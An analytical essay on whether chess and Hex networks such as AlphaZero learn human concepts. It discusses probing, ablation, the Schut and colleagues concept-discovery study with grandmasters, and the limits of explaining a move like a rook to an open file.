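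That caveat matters a lot for mobility. Any network that plays well has to learn where the pieces can go, so people and networks have little room to differ. Hex is a second example, but it is also a game with fixed rules and a small board. The image and language examples come from messier domains, but those networks learned from people. To support the last step of the argument, researchers would need a network that learned a messier task without human data.

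Another objection is that people chose which concepts to test. McGrath and colleagues probed for 209 human concepts, so they can show how many of those the network represents, but not how much of what it represents matches human concepts. Probes may also be able to read many things from a trained network that nobody would call a concept. A useful control would be a function as complicated as mobility but useless in chess, such as the number of squares a rook could reach if only pieces on dark squares blocked it. If a probe could read this as accurately as real mobility, the match with human concepts would be weak evidence about the structure of chess. The scrambled boards in the Hex study serve a similar purpose.

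A concept can also be decodable from a network that doesn't use it. This weakens claims about rediscovery less than claims about why a network chose a move, because training must still have made mobility decodable. But if total mobility is only a by-product of working out each piece's moves, the network and people share the concept of a reachable square, not the advice to keep pieces mobile.

A network can share human concepts and still have different preferences. McGrath and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied White's first moves were in AlphaZero's policy and in recorded human games. Entropy is 4.32 bits when all 20 possible first moves are equally likely.

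| Player | Early | Late | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 4.32 bits (start of training) | 2.86 bits (end of training) | 20, then about 7 |
| People | 0.33 bits (1400 to 1800) | 1.87 bits (end of the twentieth century) | About 1.3, then about 3.7 |

AlphaZero began with every move and narrowed its choices, while people began with almost only one move and added others. The two histories look quite different, even allowing for McGrath and colleagues' warning that the human record comes mostly from fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's includes its beginner stage.

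The convergence argument is fairly strong for other self-taught chess networks, especially since probes found similar concepts in Leela. For networks in general, it justifies looking for human concepts but not assuming they are there.

### The explanation argument

1. The network represents a human concept.
2. The network's move follows the advice that goes with the concept.
3. So the concept explains the move.

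A match with human concepts doesn't show that a network chose a move for the reason a human would, because it might have chosen the same move for another reason. McGrath and colleagues make the weaker, more plausible claim that people would struggle to understand even an accurate account of a network's decisions if its representations had nothing in common with human concepts. A match makes an explanation in familiar terms possible, but someone still has to check that the explanation is true.

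In Hex, a dead cell can't affect the result, whichever player fills it, so filling it wastes a move. Lovering and colleagues had their program continue games against itself from boards with dead cells. At the end of training, it still filled them in about 25% of the tests. Probes also detected dead cells less accurately than most of the patterns that help a player connect. An interpreter who found this concept in the network and concluded that the program avoids dead cells would often be wrong.

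Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid wasting a move if it will win anyway. Training rewards it for winning, not for winning efficiently. If they are right, the program should fill dead cells when it can lose a move and still win, but rarely when a wasted move would lose it the game. Sorting the failures this way would test the explanation.

They also found that the program's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did, probably because its search picked up the patterns first. At that stage, attributing the better play to the network's representation of a pattern would have meant crediting the wrong part of the program.

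In chess, suppose someone says that a network moved its rook to d1 because the d-file was open. If the explanation is faithful, it should predict the following:

- A pawn on d2, which closes the file, reduces the network's preference for the move more than a knight there does, after allowing for the other effects of moving those pieces.
- Weakening the activations that represent the open file makes the move less likely.
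- When the network misreads an open file as closed, it undervalues the move.
- When the file is open but useless, for example because the opponent guards every square the rook could enter on, the network still overvalues the move.

A strong network is more likely to fail the last prediction than the others. If it values the rook correctly even when the file is useless, it must be using something besides the simple rule. "The file was open" may then be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why the network is better than the rule.

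### The remainder argument

1. Human concepts account for only part of what the network computes.
2. The network plays better than people do.
3. So its advantage probably comes from the part that human concepts leave out.
4. So an interpreter who looks only for human concepts will miss what matters most.

The third step is the weakest. The network may use the same concepts as people but weigh them more accurately, or the program's advantage may come from search. A large remainder may also be unimportant, since it can include noise and information that never affects a move. A poor match with a human formula can also mean that the formula was wrong, as may be true of king safety in Stockfish.

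In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) divided knowledge into what people and machines share, what only people have and what only machines have. They looked for the last kind in AlphaZero. Their journal paper followed in PNAS in 2025.

For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line it considered worse. They recorded the network's activations after each move, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the other, and searched for a list of weights v:

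minimise Σ |v_i|, subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t

The result is a direction in the activations that has as little weight as possible and is stronger throughout the preferred line than in the inferior one. As printed, a list of zeros would satisfy the formula, so the program presumably also required a minimum gap. To make accidental solutions less likely, the researchers added more inferior lines that branched off at later moves. To focus on advanced ideas, they used only positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a version of itself rated 75 Elo lower.

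Many of these directions could be familiar concepts or quirks of one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. With the first, they tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they plot, this checkpoint improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

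The second filter tested for novelty. They ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of human directions. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

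The novelty filter measures what happens in human games, not what people know. A grandmaster may understand a manoeuvre that rarely appears in games because opponents prevent it. Passing the filter is therefore only modest evidence that a concept is new to people.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each spent two hours on a first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's solutions and two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player was tested on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written reasoning was wrong.

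| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the sample is tiny. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version, reports that results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. It gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten concepts that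 changed would rise about 5% of the time.

The study also had no control group of grandmasters. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might learn to look for quiet, counterintuitive moves without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players already search for such moves. They could have tested it by teaching some players with random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the networks. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

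In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop went to g5 first, provoked Black's pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king enough for White to later give up a queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether such a mistake shows a missing concept. Strong players know about provoking pawn weaknesses, but may miss a critical move when calculating what follows. This is a good objection to the claim that the idea was new, but it doesn't explain the players' later improvement, since their ability to calculate presumably didn't change much in a few hours.

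Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea and that the novelty may lie in how AlphaZero combines it with the sacrifice. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. For example, it seems to give less weight to material and more to space and active pieces.

If the study is right, part of what human concepts leave unexplained is how the network trades those concepts off against each other, rather than concepts missing from the list. An interpreter could find every human concept in a network and still be unable to predict its moves without knowing these trade-offs. The study makes this plausible, but doesn't show that the trade-offs matter more than the concepts themselves.

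### How far one may say "it likes the open file"

Suppose a program moves its rook from a1 to an open d-file, and a commentator says that it likes the open file. The comment implies that the network recognises open files and scores them favourably, and that this partly explains the move. The evidence determines how much of this an interpreter can assert.

| Evidence | What it supports | What might still be wrong |
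| --- | --- | --- |
| A picture of a neuron with positive weights for rooks on the d-file and negative weights for pawns | The neuron's weights resemble the open-file rule | The neuron may never be active, or later layers may ignore it |
| A probe that reads open files well from the trained network, but badly from the raw input and an untrained network | Training made information about open files readable | The network may not use the information |
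| Higher scores for rooks on open files, after allowing for material and mobility | The network tends to favour positions with this feature | Another advantage that often comes with open files may raise the score |
| An ablation that makes the rook move less likely | The network relies on the removed component for this move | The component may handle rook moves in general |

An ablation needs comparisons before anyone can name the component. Litman's supposed fork detector turned out to affect many knight moves that weren't forks. With invented numbers for the change in each move's logit, the same check for open files might look like this:

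| Move, all equally good | If the component handles open files | If it handles rook moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rook to an open file | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Rook to a closed file | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Knight to an open file | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only the middle row distinguishes the two explanations.

Schut and colleagues come close to a causal test for open files. They checked their method on 14 themes from a collection of strategic puzzles, including open files. For each theme, they looked for a direction that was stronger in AlphaZero's preferred lines than in inferior ones. The open-files direction met this condition on essentially all held-out positions at each of four layers.

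But a direction that only detected good lines could also pass. AlphaZero's search had rated the preferred lines higher, and two of the four layers belong to the part of the network that computes the value. Directions for the other 13 themes also passed at least 80% of the time at every layer, as we would expect if they all partly detected good lines.

Schut and colleagues then strengthened each direction inside the network:

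new activations = (1 − α) z + α β (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

This helped AlphaZero solve more of the puzzles for the corresponding themes, and directions that had passed the first test more reliably helped more. The results combine all the themes, so they don't show the effect for open files alone. The formula also shrinks the original activations. With β at 0.01, the value that worked best, and α at 0.5, for example, it halves them and adds a vector only 0.5% as long as they were. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the shrinking, which an experimenter could check by leaving out v. Strengthening the open-files direction on puzzles about other themes would show whether it represents open files or just good moves.

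An interpreter can conclude that AlphaZero's network contains information related to open files, but not that this information leads it to put rooks on them. An interpreter can also conclude that Stockfish 14.1's network tends to favour a side that controls an open file. Neither result explains why a program made a particular rook move.
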